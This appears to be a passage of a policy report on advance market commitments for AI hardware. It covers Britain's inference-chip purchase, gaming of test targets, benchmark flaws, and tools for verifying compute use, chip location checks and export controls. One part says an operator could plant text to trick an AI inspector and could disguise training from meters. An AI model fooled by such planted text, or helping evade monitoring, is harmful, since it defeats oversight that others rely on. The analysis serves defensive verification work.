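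## Writing a target that can be tested: Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

Every form of pull funding depends on a test or a measurement, and a bad one can make the funder pay for the wrong thing. A usable target specification has to meet four conditions:

1. A third party can measure whether a product meets it.
2. Gaming it costs a firm more than meeting it.
3. A product that meets it will still be useful on delivery.
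4. Meeting it lowers the harm that the funder cares about.

A third party has to do the measuring because the funder and the firm both have a financial stake in the result. Two laboratories that test the same unit should also get the same answer, or the losing side will dispute the result.

Some simple algebra shows when gaming pays. Suppose a proper device costs H to develop, a fake costs C, the payment is P, and the test catches a fake with probability q. An honest firm earns P − H, and a cheat earns (1 − q) × P − C on average. Honesty is the better choice if:

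q × P > H − C

If a proper device costs £20 million, a fake costs £2 million and the payment is £30 million, the test has to catch more than 60% of fakes to make faking less profitable than building the proper device. A £30 million fine for cheats would lower that threshold to 30%, but a small company couldn't pay it. The same calculation applies to a firm that breaks no rule but builds something that does little except pass the test.

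A product can also pass a fair test without reducing the harm. The vaccine target profile avoided this problem because scientists already knew which strains caused the disease. A device that monitors a data centre might work perfectly even if the operator moves the forbidden work to another building.

### What Britain promised

The closest thing to an AMC for defensive AI hardware is a British scheme for ordinary AI chips. In November 2025, UK ministers promised in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* to be the "first customer" for start-ups that build AI hardware, with up to £100 million. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), that the government would buy chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark,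 subject to due diligence. He did not name the benchmark.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published on 8 June 2026, raised the sum to £150 million and specified inference chips, which run trained AI models. The chips will go into a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives British researchers and small firms free computing. The government plans to spend another £250 million of that budget on specialised chips later, and the remaining £350 million on established suppliers' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure.

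Ministers and officials have described the offer differently over time:

| Date | Amount | Sellers | What the chips must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Up to £100 million | British start-ups | Reach an unnamed performance benchmark |
| March 2026 | Up to £100 million | British chip companies | Reach an unnamed "high-performance benchmark" |
| June 2026 | £150 million | "Innovative startups and British firms" | Outperform the current state of the art |
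| July 2026 | £150 million | No stated restriction | Provide "novel, high-performance inference capability" |

The March wording comes from a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), and the June wording from the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) notes that the June announcement doesn't make clear whether the start-ups must be British. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes that the plan does not require the government to buy from companies based in Britain. An open competition is more likely to find the fastest chip, but if a foreign firm wins, the money does less for the industry the scheme was supposed to help.

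As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a tender notice, a numerical benchmark, rules on who may bid or the name of a winner. It had planned to award the contract in the summer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), updated on 29 July, still called the commitment "upcoming" and asked universities and other organisations to offer a site for the supercomputer. The chips are due to go live in early 2028, about 18 months after that update.

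Several other purchases are easy to mistake for this one. A record that the Cabinet Office (2026) published on 17 July on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, covers simulation software that the technology centre Digital Catapult bought from BAE Systems for £36,925. DSIT is also buying computing for AIRR from cloud providers for £250 million, the same sum as the later chip purchase. A third scheme, launched in August in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, pays firms to develop products. It had grown to £180 million by the time ministers named its first two winners in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

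The government's own definition of an AMC requires the parties to agree on technical specifications in advance. The government may have given bidders a specification in private, but firms outside the process have had no numerical target in the year since the announcement. So far the scheme looks more like an ordinary purchase of a new product than like the pneumococcal commitment, whose sponsors published the target before they signed any supplier.

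The state has also become a part-owner of companies that could bid. In August it invested in OLIX, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). In November, its venture fund and the British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million that valued Fractile at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Owning shares in a bidder gives the state a reason to accept its products even if they are bad, whereas a funder usually has a reason to reject even good ones.

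Fractile's round was more than three times the size of the whole AMC and closed when no award had been announced, so the commitment is unlikely to decide whether Fractile builds its chip, though it could help the company sell it. DSIT argues that many British firms will struggle to get past the prototype stage without a credible early customer, especially against large established suppliers. The government hopes that Britain can win 5% of the world market, worth $50 billion. Spending £150 million (about $200 million) on a first customer would be cheap if it made any real difference to Britain's chances.

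### Why speed is easier to specify than safety

The obvious measure of an inference chip is how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model running on it produces per second, which anyone with the chip and a model could time. In City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*, Fractile's founder Walter Goodwin says that leading models tend to run at roughly 40 tokens per second on existing chips. At that speed, 100 million tokens take about a month. Computer Weekly's *Fractile expansion demonstrates UK growth opportunity* reports Fractile's claim that its design can run models up to 50 times faster at a tenth of the cost. At 50 times the speed, the same number of tokens would take about 14 hours.

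A single number still isn't enough. Suppose one chip gives a single user 2,000 tokens per second, while another serves 200 users at once at 40 tokens per second each, or 8,000 in total. The first is better for someone waiting for an answer, and the second for a busy public service. The specification would have to choose between speed per user and total speed, or set a minimum for both. It would also have to fix the price, the model and the electricity supply. The supply matters because DSIT expects the first phase of the supercomputer to use no more than 10 megawatts. Finally, the specification would need a minimum quality for the answers, because a chip can run faster by using less precise arithmetic. MLPerf, the chip industry's shared set of tests, requires a minimum accuracy for this reason.

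These details take work, but engineers know how to settle them. Safety is harder to specify because someone may be trying to defeat the product. Suppose testers try 300 tricks, chosen at random from a large pool, on a device that detects forbidden AI training, and it catches all of them. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tricks in that pool would work (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). But a cheating operator would look for one trick that worked and use it every time.

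Failures are also harder to notice. Researchers will complain within days if a chip is slow, but when a monitoring device misses a hidden training run, its reports look the same as they would if there were no run to find.

Britain's target can be measured well, at least in principle. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a test laboratory for AI hardware, the Scaling Inference Lab, with £50 million from ARIA, a government research agency, and £20 million from the business department. The lab could test the chips, but it isn't neutral, because DSIT wants it to show off British hardware to large customers and to validate new technologies with the state's venture fund, which holds the shares in Fractile and OLIX.

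Chip makers would find the target hard to game if payment depended on real use, because AIRR's users run many kinds of work and a chip tuned to one test model would disappoint them. If the government instead pays as soon as the chips pass an acceptance test, makers have a reason to tune them for that test. The government hasn't published which it will do.

The chips might not be impressive by the time they arrive. If the best chips doubled in speed every year, one that was three times as fast as anything on sale in mid-2026 would be only about 6% faster than the best chips in early 2028. "Outperforms the state of the art" could mean the best chips on either date. Using the earlier date gives the firm a fixed goal, but the government risks buying something ordinary. Using the later date protects the government from that risk, but the firm wouldn't know in advance how fast its chip has to be.

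The scheme was never intended to make AI safer, so it fails the last condition. DSIT writes that public buyers can set expectations for both performance and security, but its published descriptions of the AMC mention only performance. Its separate £18 million hardware security programme funds research. The government could add a security requirement to the £250 million purchase, which would be much easier than starting a new commitment because it already intends to buy the chips.

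### Lessons from AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks are useful evidence of how targets fail, because companies compete hard for high scores and outsiders examine the results. Nobody pays a company directly for its score, so a target with £150 million attached would probably attract more gaming.

SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on 500 real software problems, and counts a code change as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a system that solved all 500 problems correctly could have lost up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

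If a contract had used this benchmark, the funder could have refused to pay a firm with a good product and paid one whose model had memorized the answers. OpenAI produced the benchmark in 2024 by having software developers screen out bad problems from a larger collection, but the screening missed these errors. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative, in 2026. A funder that replaces a test that no longer works should expect to pay for checking the new one too.

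ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. If a prize had required 85%, Astra would have won it only with the second setup.

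The foundation sensibly uses the standard setup to compare models, but a buyer who planned to run the model with OpenAI's software could reasonably care more about the other score. A contract could use either score, provided that the funder chose it in advance. The same choice arises with chips, because their speed depends heavily on the maker's software.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly a target can become too easy. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A funder who had offered a prize in July 2025 for solving half the problems, expecting to wait five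 years, would have paid out within 14 months for progress that AI companies were making anyway.

Epoch also had to correct errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in a June 2026 revision, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If a prize had depended on the benchmark, a firm that had narrowly passed or failed the old version would have had good reason to object.

This problem is worse for defensive products, because better AI models are also better attackers. A tool that withstands every attack by the models of 2026 may be of little use in 2028. The specification therefore has to define the attacker as well as the product, for example as "the strongest publicly available model on the day of the test". The firm then bears a risk it can't control, and will want more money for it.

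### Remedies and what they cost

Hidden tests are the usual protection against memorised answers. Their main drawback is that the firm can't check its product against them before it invests. If the firm in the earlier $80 million example thinks a hidden test would wrongly reject a working device one time in five, its chance of payment falls from 25% to 20%, and the fund has to grow to $100 million.

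The funder can reduce this fear by publishing sample tests of the same kind. It can also publish a hash of the hidden tests when it makes the offer, so that firms can later confirm the tests were not changed. A hidden test is much less useful once a firm has taken it, so the funder needs people who can keep writing new ones. Britain has begun to pay for some of this expertise with a contract for a *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), which will develop new tools for testing AI systems.

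If someone will try to defeat a product, the funder can hire teams to attack it. The specification might require that no team given £500,000 and three months manages to hide a forbidden training run from the device. This turns a vague goal into something a third party can measure, and the test stays up to date because each new team uses the latest tools.

A firm waiting for an £80 million payment could, however, offer a team of attackers £5 million, ten times the team's budget, to keep quiet about a flaw. The funder can pay a bonus for each flaw and hire several teams that don't know about each other, so that the firm would have to find and bribe all of them. The result also depends on the attackers' skill. Verification has only about 15 full-time engineers by Milton's count, and some of the people best able to defeat a device probably work for the firms that would sell it.

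An expert panel can reject a product that passes the tests but is plainly useless, as Frontier's reviewers can. But firms then have to guess what the panel will think. The funder could give the panel only the power to reject products, and require every rejection to have a reason listed in the contract, a two-thirds majority and a written explanation. Pfizer and GSK signed even though Gavi's committee had broad power to reject vaccines that met the conditions. But their vaccines were nearly finished, and a firm with years of research ahead of it might not accept such terms.

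Staged specifications let the funder learn from early products before setting the next target. Britain's plan is staged this way, with £150 million first and £250 million as the technology matures. But a firm can't rely on the second stage when it decides whether to invest in the first, and the winner of the first contract will be well placed to influence the next specification.

A formula that the funder sets in advance would avoid some of this. The government could promise full price for chips that are at least 50% faster than the best ones on sale at delivery, and three-quarters of the price for chips that only match them. Taxpayers would then not pay full price for an outdated chip, and the firm would not lose the whole sale if Nvidia's chips improved more than expected.

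Spreading payment over several years of use makes cheating less profitable. The device in the earlier example costs £20 million to build properly and £2 million to fake. Suppose each test catches a fake 40% of the time. If the firm gets £30 million after a single test, it earns £10 million by being honest and an average of £16 million by cheating. If the funder instead pays in five yearly instalments, starting on delivery, and runs a new test before each, an investor who wants a return of 15% a year would need instalments of about £7.8 million to match £30 million paid at once. The honest firm still earns £10 million in present value, but the cheat now earns an average of only about £7.4 million, because it will probably lose most of the later payments.

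The funder has to promise £39 million in total instead of £30 million, and a small firm has to borrow against the later instalments. The calculation also assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the fake. If the same trick fools all five, the extra tests achieve nothing. Ordinary use would test AIRR's chips in varied ways at no extra cost, because researchers keep bringing new work. It would not do this for a monitoring device, so the funder would have to pay new attackers each year.

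Hiring three teams of attackers at £500,000 each, every year for five years, would cost the funder £7.5 million per competing device, a quarter of the original £30 million payment. A single testing body that served several commitments would spread some of the cost, but it would have to exist before the first firm decided whether to invest.

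## Tools for verifying how AI computing power is used

Amodo's pilot reruns some of the work, which is one of four ways to check how someone else uses AI computing power without reading their models or their customers' data. These methods differ in what they can prove and in how easily a funder could write a target for them.

### Four kinds of tool

The least intrusive tool is a meter that records a data centre's power use from outside. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work in step, so power use is high, with large, coordinated peaks. Running finished models for customers tends to use less power, at a steadier rate. A meter could therefore show what type of work is under way without any data leaving the building, but not which model is running or what people use it for. The Institute for Progress considers it an open question whether meters would work against an operator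 who disguises training as ordinary use or tampers with the device.

Rerunning samples of the work is more like a tax audit. The operator keeps a record of every job, and the checker repeats a random sample on trusted machines. Amodo's network taps are meant to stop an operator from rewriting the record afterwards. The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of false jobs the checker wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If 0.1% of the recorded jobs are false, about 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is a tiny share of the work in a data centre that runs millions of jobs a week.

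This method shows that the recorded work is what the operator says it is, but it cannot detect work that left no record, such as work on chips whose wires bypass the taps. Because of rounding, AI chips also don't always give exactly the same result twice, so the checker has to accept small differences. A dishonest operator can try to hide cheating within that margin.

A cryptographic proof gives stronger evidence for a narrower claim. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model, then attaches to an answer a short mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, and faking one is practically impossible if the software has no flaws. However, the proof does not show what else the data centre did that day. Producing it also takes far more computing than producing the answer, an overhead that IFP calls unacceptably high. Operators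 could reduce the overhead by proving only a random sample of answers. If a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in a million would add 1% to the total computing.

An AI inspector would be an AI system that both sides trust. It would read the confidential code, data and logs and report only whether the operator had broken the agreement. Its memory would then be wiped so that no other information got out. It could check things that no meter can measure, such as whether a training run followed an agreed plan. But the operator supplies everything the inspector reads, and can plant text designed to trick it. IFP expects a constant contest between new tricks and new defences. Both sides would also need to trust the machine the inspector runs on and be sure that the wipe had worked. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running sensitive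 computations like this in a data centre that both countries have inspected, and Amodo is working on memory wipes.

Chip makers can also build verification into the chips themselves, but the tools above could work with hardware that data centres already have. These tools work better together. For example, a meter might reveal work that the operator left out of its records, and rerunning would check the work that was recorded. None of them can find a secret data centre, so IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track where foreign competitors keep their computing power, as they track nuclear material.

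According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### An agreement that does not exist

A government may not need these tools at home. IFP thinks the United States may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies through the threat of legal action. The tools matter most between parties that distrust each other and share no court, so most of the demand would come from an agreement between countries. Rival companies could also use them, for instance to show one another that none of them is training models on dangerous virology data.

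Neither kind of agreement exists, and the prospects are uncertain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants governments and industry to control its pace and the United States to seek coordination with China, but as of November 2026 that coordination was still mostly a proposal. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House is further along. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. None of the milestones in the article concerns how the companies use their computing power.

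Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government, thinks a treaty with China has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, he predicts that Trump and Xi will instead make a deal directly after an AI accident kills people. He says the technology to check China's compliance with such a deal does not exist.

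If Harris is right, the demand would be large and would appear suddenly. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert and used AI heavily for his research, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Verification tools would let them turn back on. If a data centre cost its owner $1 billion a year and $10 million worth of meters allowed it to stay open, the owner would gladly pay for them, but only once the alternative was closure. A firm that started developing the meters then would be years too late.

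It is also unclear which tools an agreement would need. Amodo gives three examples of claims that a company or country might have to prove: that its chips only run finished models, that a model has passed certain safety tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. A meter helps with the first claim but is little use for the other two. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would make any data centre that trains AI publish the size of its training runs and prove that it is running the code it claims. Because a meter is little use for proving which code ran, a company that makes meters could have few customers even if the two countries signed Plan A.

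### The Institute for Progress plan

In August 2026 IFP proposed an AI Verification Consortium that would start work before there is an agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, would lead it with industry. The consortium would decide which claims the tools should prove and by when. It would also give grants, set up shared test clusters, run prizes and coordinate the building of a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

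Charities could set up the consortium without the government. IFP prefers to include the government because rival AI companies may not cooperate otherwise, and because officials can say which claims an international agreement would need. It acknowledges that American involvement could make other governments trust the tools less. That is a serious drawback, since China would have to accept them too, but IFP thinks speed matters more.

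The plan includes two kinds of prize. The simpler kind would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem. IFP suggests one prize for using telemetry (readings such as power use and temperature) to work out what a data centre is doing, and another for speeding up cryptographic proofs of AI work. Contestants would get no money in advance and no regular access to hardware, so the organisers would not have to select who takes part.

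The other prize is a contest between teams that have real hardware. It would run roughly as follows:

1. AI companies and governments describe the agreements they might want one day.
2. Teams, which could include companies and national AI institutes, propose verification systems, and judges pick the best.
3. Each team gets a budget and full control of a small cluster drawing perhaps less than one megawatt, on which it does real AI work.
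4. The teams make mock agreements, such as a ban on training or on running a particular model.
5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement unnoticed, and to teams that prove another has broken one.

IFP chose prizes because some areas have clear goals but no known best team or approach. A funder can set an ambitious goal without losing much if everyone fails, and prizes also attract talented people and make a new field more prestigious. American law already allows federal agencies to run prize competitions with private money and private administrators. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the plan, say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides. They want measures that cost little if the risks turn out to be small, and a prize costs little if nobody wins it.

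IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. With four teams and one rack each, the contest would need more than $12 million worth of hardware, plus money for staff, power and prizes. IFP hopes that companies will donate the machines. It doesn't say how large any of the prizes would be, so it is unclear whether they would cover the cost of a serious attempt.

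The simple prizes have a different weakness. They would not provide access to hardware, which IFP calls a major bottleneck. This may not matter much for faster proofs, because entrants can do much of the work on rented machines. But it matters for telemetry, because IFP wants entrants to show that their systems resist tampering, and they can't do this without a cluster to test on. The organisers would have to lend finalists time on a shared cluster.

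IFP admits that no mock competition, including the larger contest, could match the attacks of a major country's intelligence services. A contest is also unlikely to reveal whether someone could blackmail an employee or plant a flaw in the hardware, so IFP wants experts to look for such weaknesses on paper first. Lucid Computing, one of the firms developing the idea, would be a natural entrant, so it should not write the contest's rules.

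As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly launched the consortium or a prize for verification tools, or ordered the tools in quantity. Current work consists of research and pilots. Besides Amodo's pilot, Lucid runs a test cluster of Nvidia H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks verification tools. According to Amodo, the attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. A funder would need a similar arrangement to judge a prize.

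There may also be more potential entrants than the small number of full-time engineers suggests. More than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss cryptographic proofs, rerunning, sensors and related methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May.

### Which tools a funder could specify now

Faster cryptographic proofs come closest to a target that is measurable, hard to game and useful on delivery. A funder could offer a prize for proving that an answer came from a named, openly available model, using no more than 100 times the computing needed to produce the answer. Anyone could check the winning entry by running it. The prize would be hard to game because a false proof fails the check, although the funder should hold back some of the money in case someone finds a flaw in the software. Because the limit is a multiple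 of the model's own computing, the target would stay relevant as models grow.

Systems that check recorded work by rerunning it can be given a testable target. A tester could run 10,000 jobs on a test cluster, secretly falsify 100 of them, and count how many the system caught and how much it slowed the cluster down. The tester should also count false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every week and the system wrongly accused an operator in 1% of checks, it would make 520 false accusations a year, any of which could damage an agreement. Testing whether an operator can route work around the taps is harder and requires hired attackers with time on a real cluster.

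Early evidence suggests that meters may easily tell AI training from ordinary use when nobody is hiding anything, according to IFP, so a prize for doing only that would pay for a meter that is useless against a cheat. A better target is how much a cheat must slow training to make it look like ordinary use. If training has to run at 40% of its normal speed, a 100-day run takes 250 days. A team of attackers could measure this slowdown on a test cluster, but only for the disguises they thought of. A funder could set such a target once the team and cluster were available.

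No one could write a fair test for an AI inspector yet, because there is no list of the tricks it must withstand and new ones appear with each generation of models. The correct answers also depend on rules that nobody has agreed on. IFP's examples include a rule that allows a type of training only if it makes models safer, which IFP says may be impossible to verify even in principle. A funder could still offer a prize for part of the system, such as proving that a machine has erased its memory.

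| Tool | What it would prove | Testable target now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proofs | A given model produced a given answer | Yes, computing cost per proof | Other work in the same data centre |
| Rerunning samples | Recorded work is what the operator says it is | Yes, for recorded work | Work that leaves no record |
| Outside meters | Training or ordinary use | Only with attackers and a test cluster | Disguised training |
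| AI inspectors | Compliance with detailed rules | No, except for parts such as memory wiping | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

All four fall short on reducing harm, because even a tool that works perfectly prevents no harm until someone is required to install it. A prize can pay for the invention, but it gives firms no reason to keep a production line open for an agreement that may never be reached.

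### A contract for an agreement that may not happen

A group of buyers could promise to buy a set number of metering units if an agreement is signed, and to pay the manufacturer a smaller fee for being ready if it is not. In an invented example, a firm spends $20 million developing a meter that has a 50% chance of passing the attackers' tests. If the meter passes, keeping the design up to date and the production line ready costs $15 million over five years. If an agreement is signed by then, the buyers order 2,000 units, which cost $10,000 each to make.

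The firm needs $40 million after upkeep to justify a one-in-two chance of losing $20 million, so with upkeep it must earn an average of $55 million whenever the meter passes. Write s for the chance of an agreement, M for the total margin on the units and F for the readiness fee. The firm will go ahead if:

s × M + (1 − s) × F ≥ $55 million

With a 20% chance of an agreement and no fee, the margin has to be $275 million, or $137,500 a unit, which makes the price $147,500. A $40 million fee contributes $32 million on average and lowers the price to $67,500.

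| Chance of an agreement | Price per unit without a fee | Price per unit with a $40 million fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $285,000 | $105,000 |
| 20% | $147,500 | $67,500 |
| 40% | $78,750 | $48,750 |

On average the buyers pay the same with or without the fee, about $30 million if the chance of an agreement is 20%. The fee is useful because nobody knows the chance. If the buyers think it is 20% and the firm thinks it is 10%, a contract without a fee has to offer almost twice what the buyers consider fair. With the fee, the difference is much smaller. The fee also gives a small firm some income that doesn't depend on politics, which a bank may lend against. Governments can influence whether an agreement happens and the firm can't, so it makes sense for them to carry most of the risk that it doesn't.

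The calculation leaves out the cost of waiting; including it would raise all the prices. It also assumes that the firm is ready when it says it is. The buyers could test this by ordering 20 units without warning each year and giving them to a new team of attackers. A firm that delivered late or failed the test would lose part of its fee.

The contract also has to define what counts as an agreement. If only a ratified treaty counted, the firm would get just the fee after the kind of deal between presidents that Harris expects. If any joint statement counted, the buyers might have to pay for 2,000 meters that nobody would install. A better trigger is a rule, whatever its legal form, that requires data centre operators to show what type of work their chips are doing. An agreement that relied on other tools would not count, and the firm would get the fee.

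The number of units is also a guess. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes, to be on the safe side, that companies will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. An agreement might then need meters in far more buildings than planned. The buyers could include an option to buy another 10,000 units at a lower price, since the first 2,000 would already have paid for development.

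An American purchase commitment alone might produce power meters that China refuses to install. China's engineers would have to be able to take the meter apart and check that it records only power use, so the specification should require a published design. Rivals could then copy the meter, so a guaranteed order would matter more to the firm that develops it.

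## Security features in AI chips and data centres

Features built into a chip can prove more than an outside meter can, but only the chip's designer can add them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, so a funder who wants these features mainly has to get Nvidia, a very rich company, to change its plans.

### What the features do

A location check relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. If someone moved the chip from Singapore to southern China, its reply to a Singapore server would take at least 15 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but they cannot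 make it seem closer because they cannot speed the signal up.

Tao Burga of IFP argues in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that advanced chips can already do this. To fake the answers, smugglers might have to extract the key from every chip they move. Taking a chip offline is much easier, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

A secure processor can also report what software the chip is running, a process called remote attestation. At start-up it computes and signs a hash of the software, which an outsider compares with the hash of an approved version. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Google already uses such features to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But companies do not usually design these features to withstand a well-resourced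 attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves permanent marks if someone opens it, but helps only if someone inspects it. A tamper-proof enclosure would need fewer inspections but is harder to build.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine these ideas. Ammann and Dalrymple describe four parts in their essay for IFP:

1. A "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip encrypts and authenticates data and checks the chip's work against a set of rules.
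2. An interlock on the chip's data path stops work from bypassing that processor.
3. A sealed enclosure wipes the secrets and disables the chip if someone tries to open it.
4. A secure update system lets the maker fix flaws and change the rules.

An AI chip with built-in security features could prove how much computing went into training a model, or that the model had passed a safety test, without anyone sending the model to an auditor. It could also stop a training run that exceeded a set size without a licence. Nobody has a mature prototype, so a funder could not yet write a fair specification for the whole system.

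A location check is much easier to specify. A contract could require that 99% of a customer's chips respond from the approved area every week, and that a team of attackers with 50 chips and six months fail to fake a response. However, a location check can't enforce rules about who uses the chips. A chip in Malaysia can train a model for a Chinese company over the internet. The US Commerce Department brought in rules on this kind of remote access on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

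### The 2024 proposal

In a January 2024 CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers recommended that the Commerce Department offer chip makers "advance export market commitments". The name comes from advance market commitments for vaccines, but under their proposal the government would not buy anything or subsidise purchases.

The Commerce Department would promise American chip companies future access to foreign markets if they build a specific set of security features into their export-controlled chips. The department could agree not to extend controls to more countries, or it could restrict particular users and uses instead of whole countries. It could also relax its presumption that licences for China will be refused, but only for lower-risk customers there.

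The proposal leaves the list of features to the department, which would draw it up by working out who might attack the chips in each export market, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish settings where nobody is likely to tamper with the chips, where someone might do so secretly, and where the owner would do so openly. A chip for a friendly country might need only a firmware update that makes it check for a valid licence, while one for a hostile country would need much stronger physical protection. They estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security.

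This is pull funding in a loose sense, since the reward depends on a result, but it lacks most of what made the vaccine contract dependable. The recommendation sets no quantity or duration. An export policy can also change with a new rule or a new president, whereas the pneumococcal donors signed legally binding agreements.

### Conditional export controls

Burga proposes turning the idea into a Commerce Department rule. He wrote the proposal for the 2025 export rules, which let each company in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $42.5 million) a year without a licence. He thought smugglers would exploit this allowance, because anyone can set up a shell company in a few days for a few thousand dollars. He would cut the allowance to 200 chips in the countries most likely to be used for smuggling, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keep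 the 1,700 limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

To earn the certificate, a chip would have to let the maker and the department check its location regularly, or become much less useful for tasks such as training powerful models, especially in a forbidden place. Either way, it would have to resist tampering or show signs of it. Burga's draft rule suggests that defeating the protection should take time or money in proportion to the number of chips. This is a sensible standard because it can allow for an attacker who succeeds once.

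Defeating the protection would have to cost a lot to deter smugglers. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter rules, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. Burga's figures imply a legal price of about $25,000. If both are right, a smuggler could spend $10,000 a chip on defeating the protection and still make a profit.

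Burga recognises that it is hard to specify technology that does not exist yet, so he would have officials judge most applications against broad security goals. Because the export bureau is short of staff, companies would have to prove that their features work, perhaps by hiring independent attackers to test them. But officials could reject a feature that a company had spent years developing, or revoke its certificate later if someone found a flaw. Location checks are well enough understood for a fixed test, which would reduce this risk.

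He would not relax controls on China or Russia, since their governments could put enormous effort into breaking the protection. His scheme is safer than the Chinese part of the 2024 proposal, because it only tightens the rules for ordinary chips. If the certified chips turned out to be easy to tamper with, buyers still could not import more than before.

### Why Nvidia would respond

A purchase fund solves the hold-up problem, which Nvidia doesn't have because no single buyer can set its price. Nvidia has little reason to add location checks to its chips because they cost money and its foreign customers may not want an American company tracking their equipment.

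Nvidia is also too large for a normal-sized fund to matter much to it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026 from sales of less advanced chips to China, where it tells investors to expect no revenue. The $1.5 billion pneumococcal fund is worth less than two months of those sales.

Export permission can be worth far more. Under Burga's rule, the certificate would let each customer buy up to 1,500 more chips a year, worth $37.5 million. If 40 customers used the full allowance, the chip maker would sell an extra $1.5 billion of chips a year. Suppose 60% of this is profit and the security features cost $300 million to develop. The company would then earn an extra $900 million in the first year, before development costs, and recover those costs within four months. The treasury would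 pay nothing, although customers may pay higher prices and the government would give up some control over exports.

This calculation assumes that the company has spare chips to sell. If demand exceeds its output, a chip that it can't export goes to an American customer instead, and permission to export is worth only the difference in price. The CAIS Action Fund claims that every chip sold to an adversary means one fewer for American firms. If that is also true of sales to neutral countries, conditional access is a weak incentive. Nvidia's behaviour suggests it still values foreign sales. Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his 2025 bill, which would have given American companies first call on its chips.

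Small companies would get little direct benefit. A start-up that makes tamper-proof enclosures has no chips to export. It would have to sell its enclosures or license its design to a chip maker, and would then face the hold-up problem again. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that the government fund this kind of work separately, in academic and commercial laboratories.

### When the controls loosen anyway

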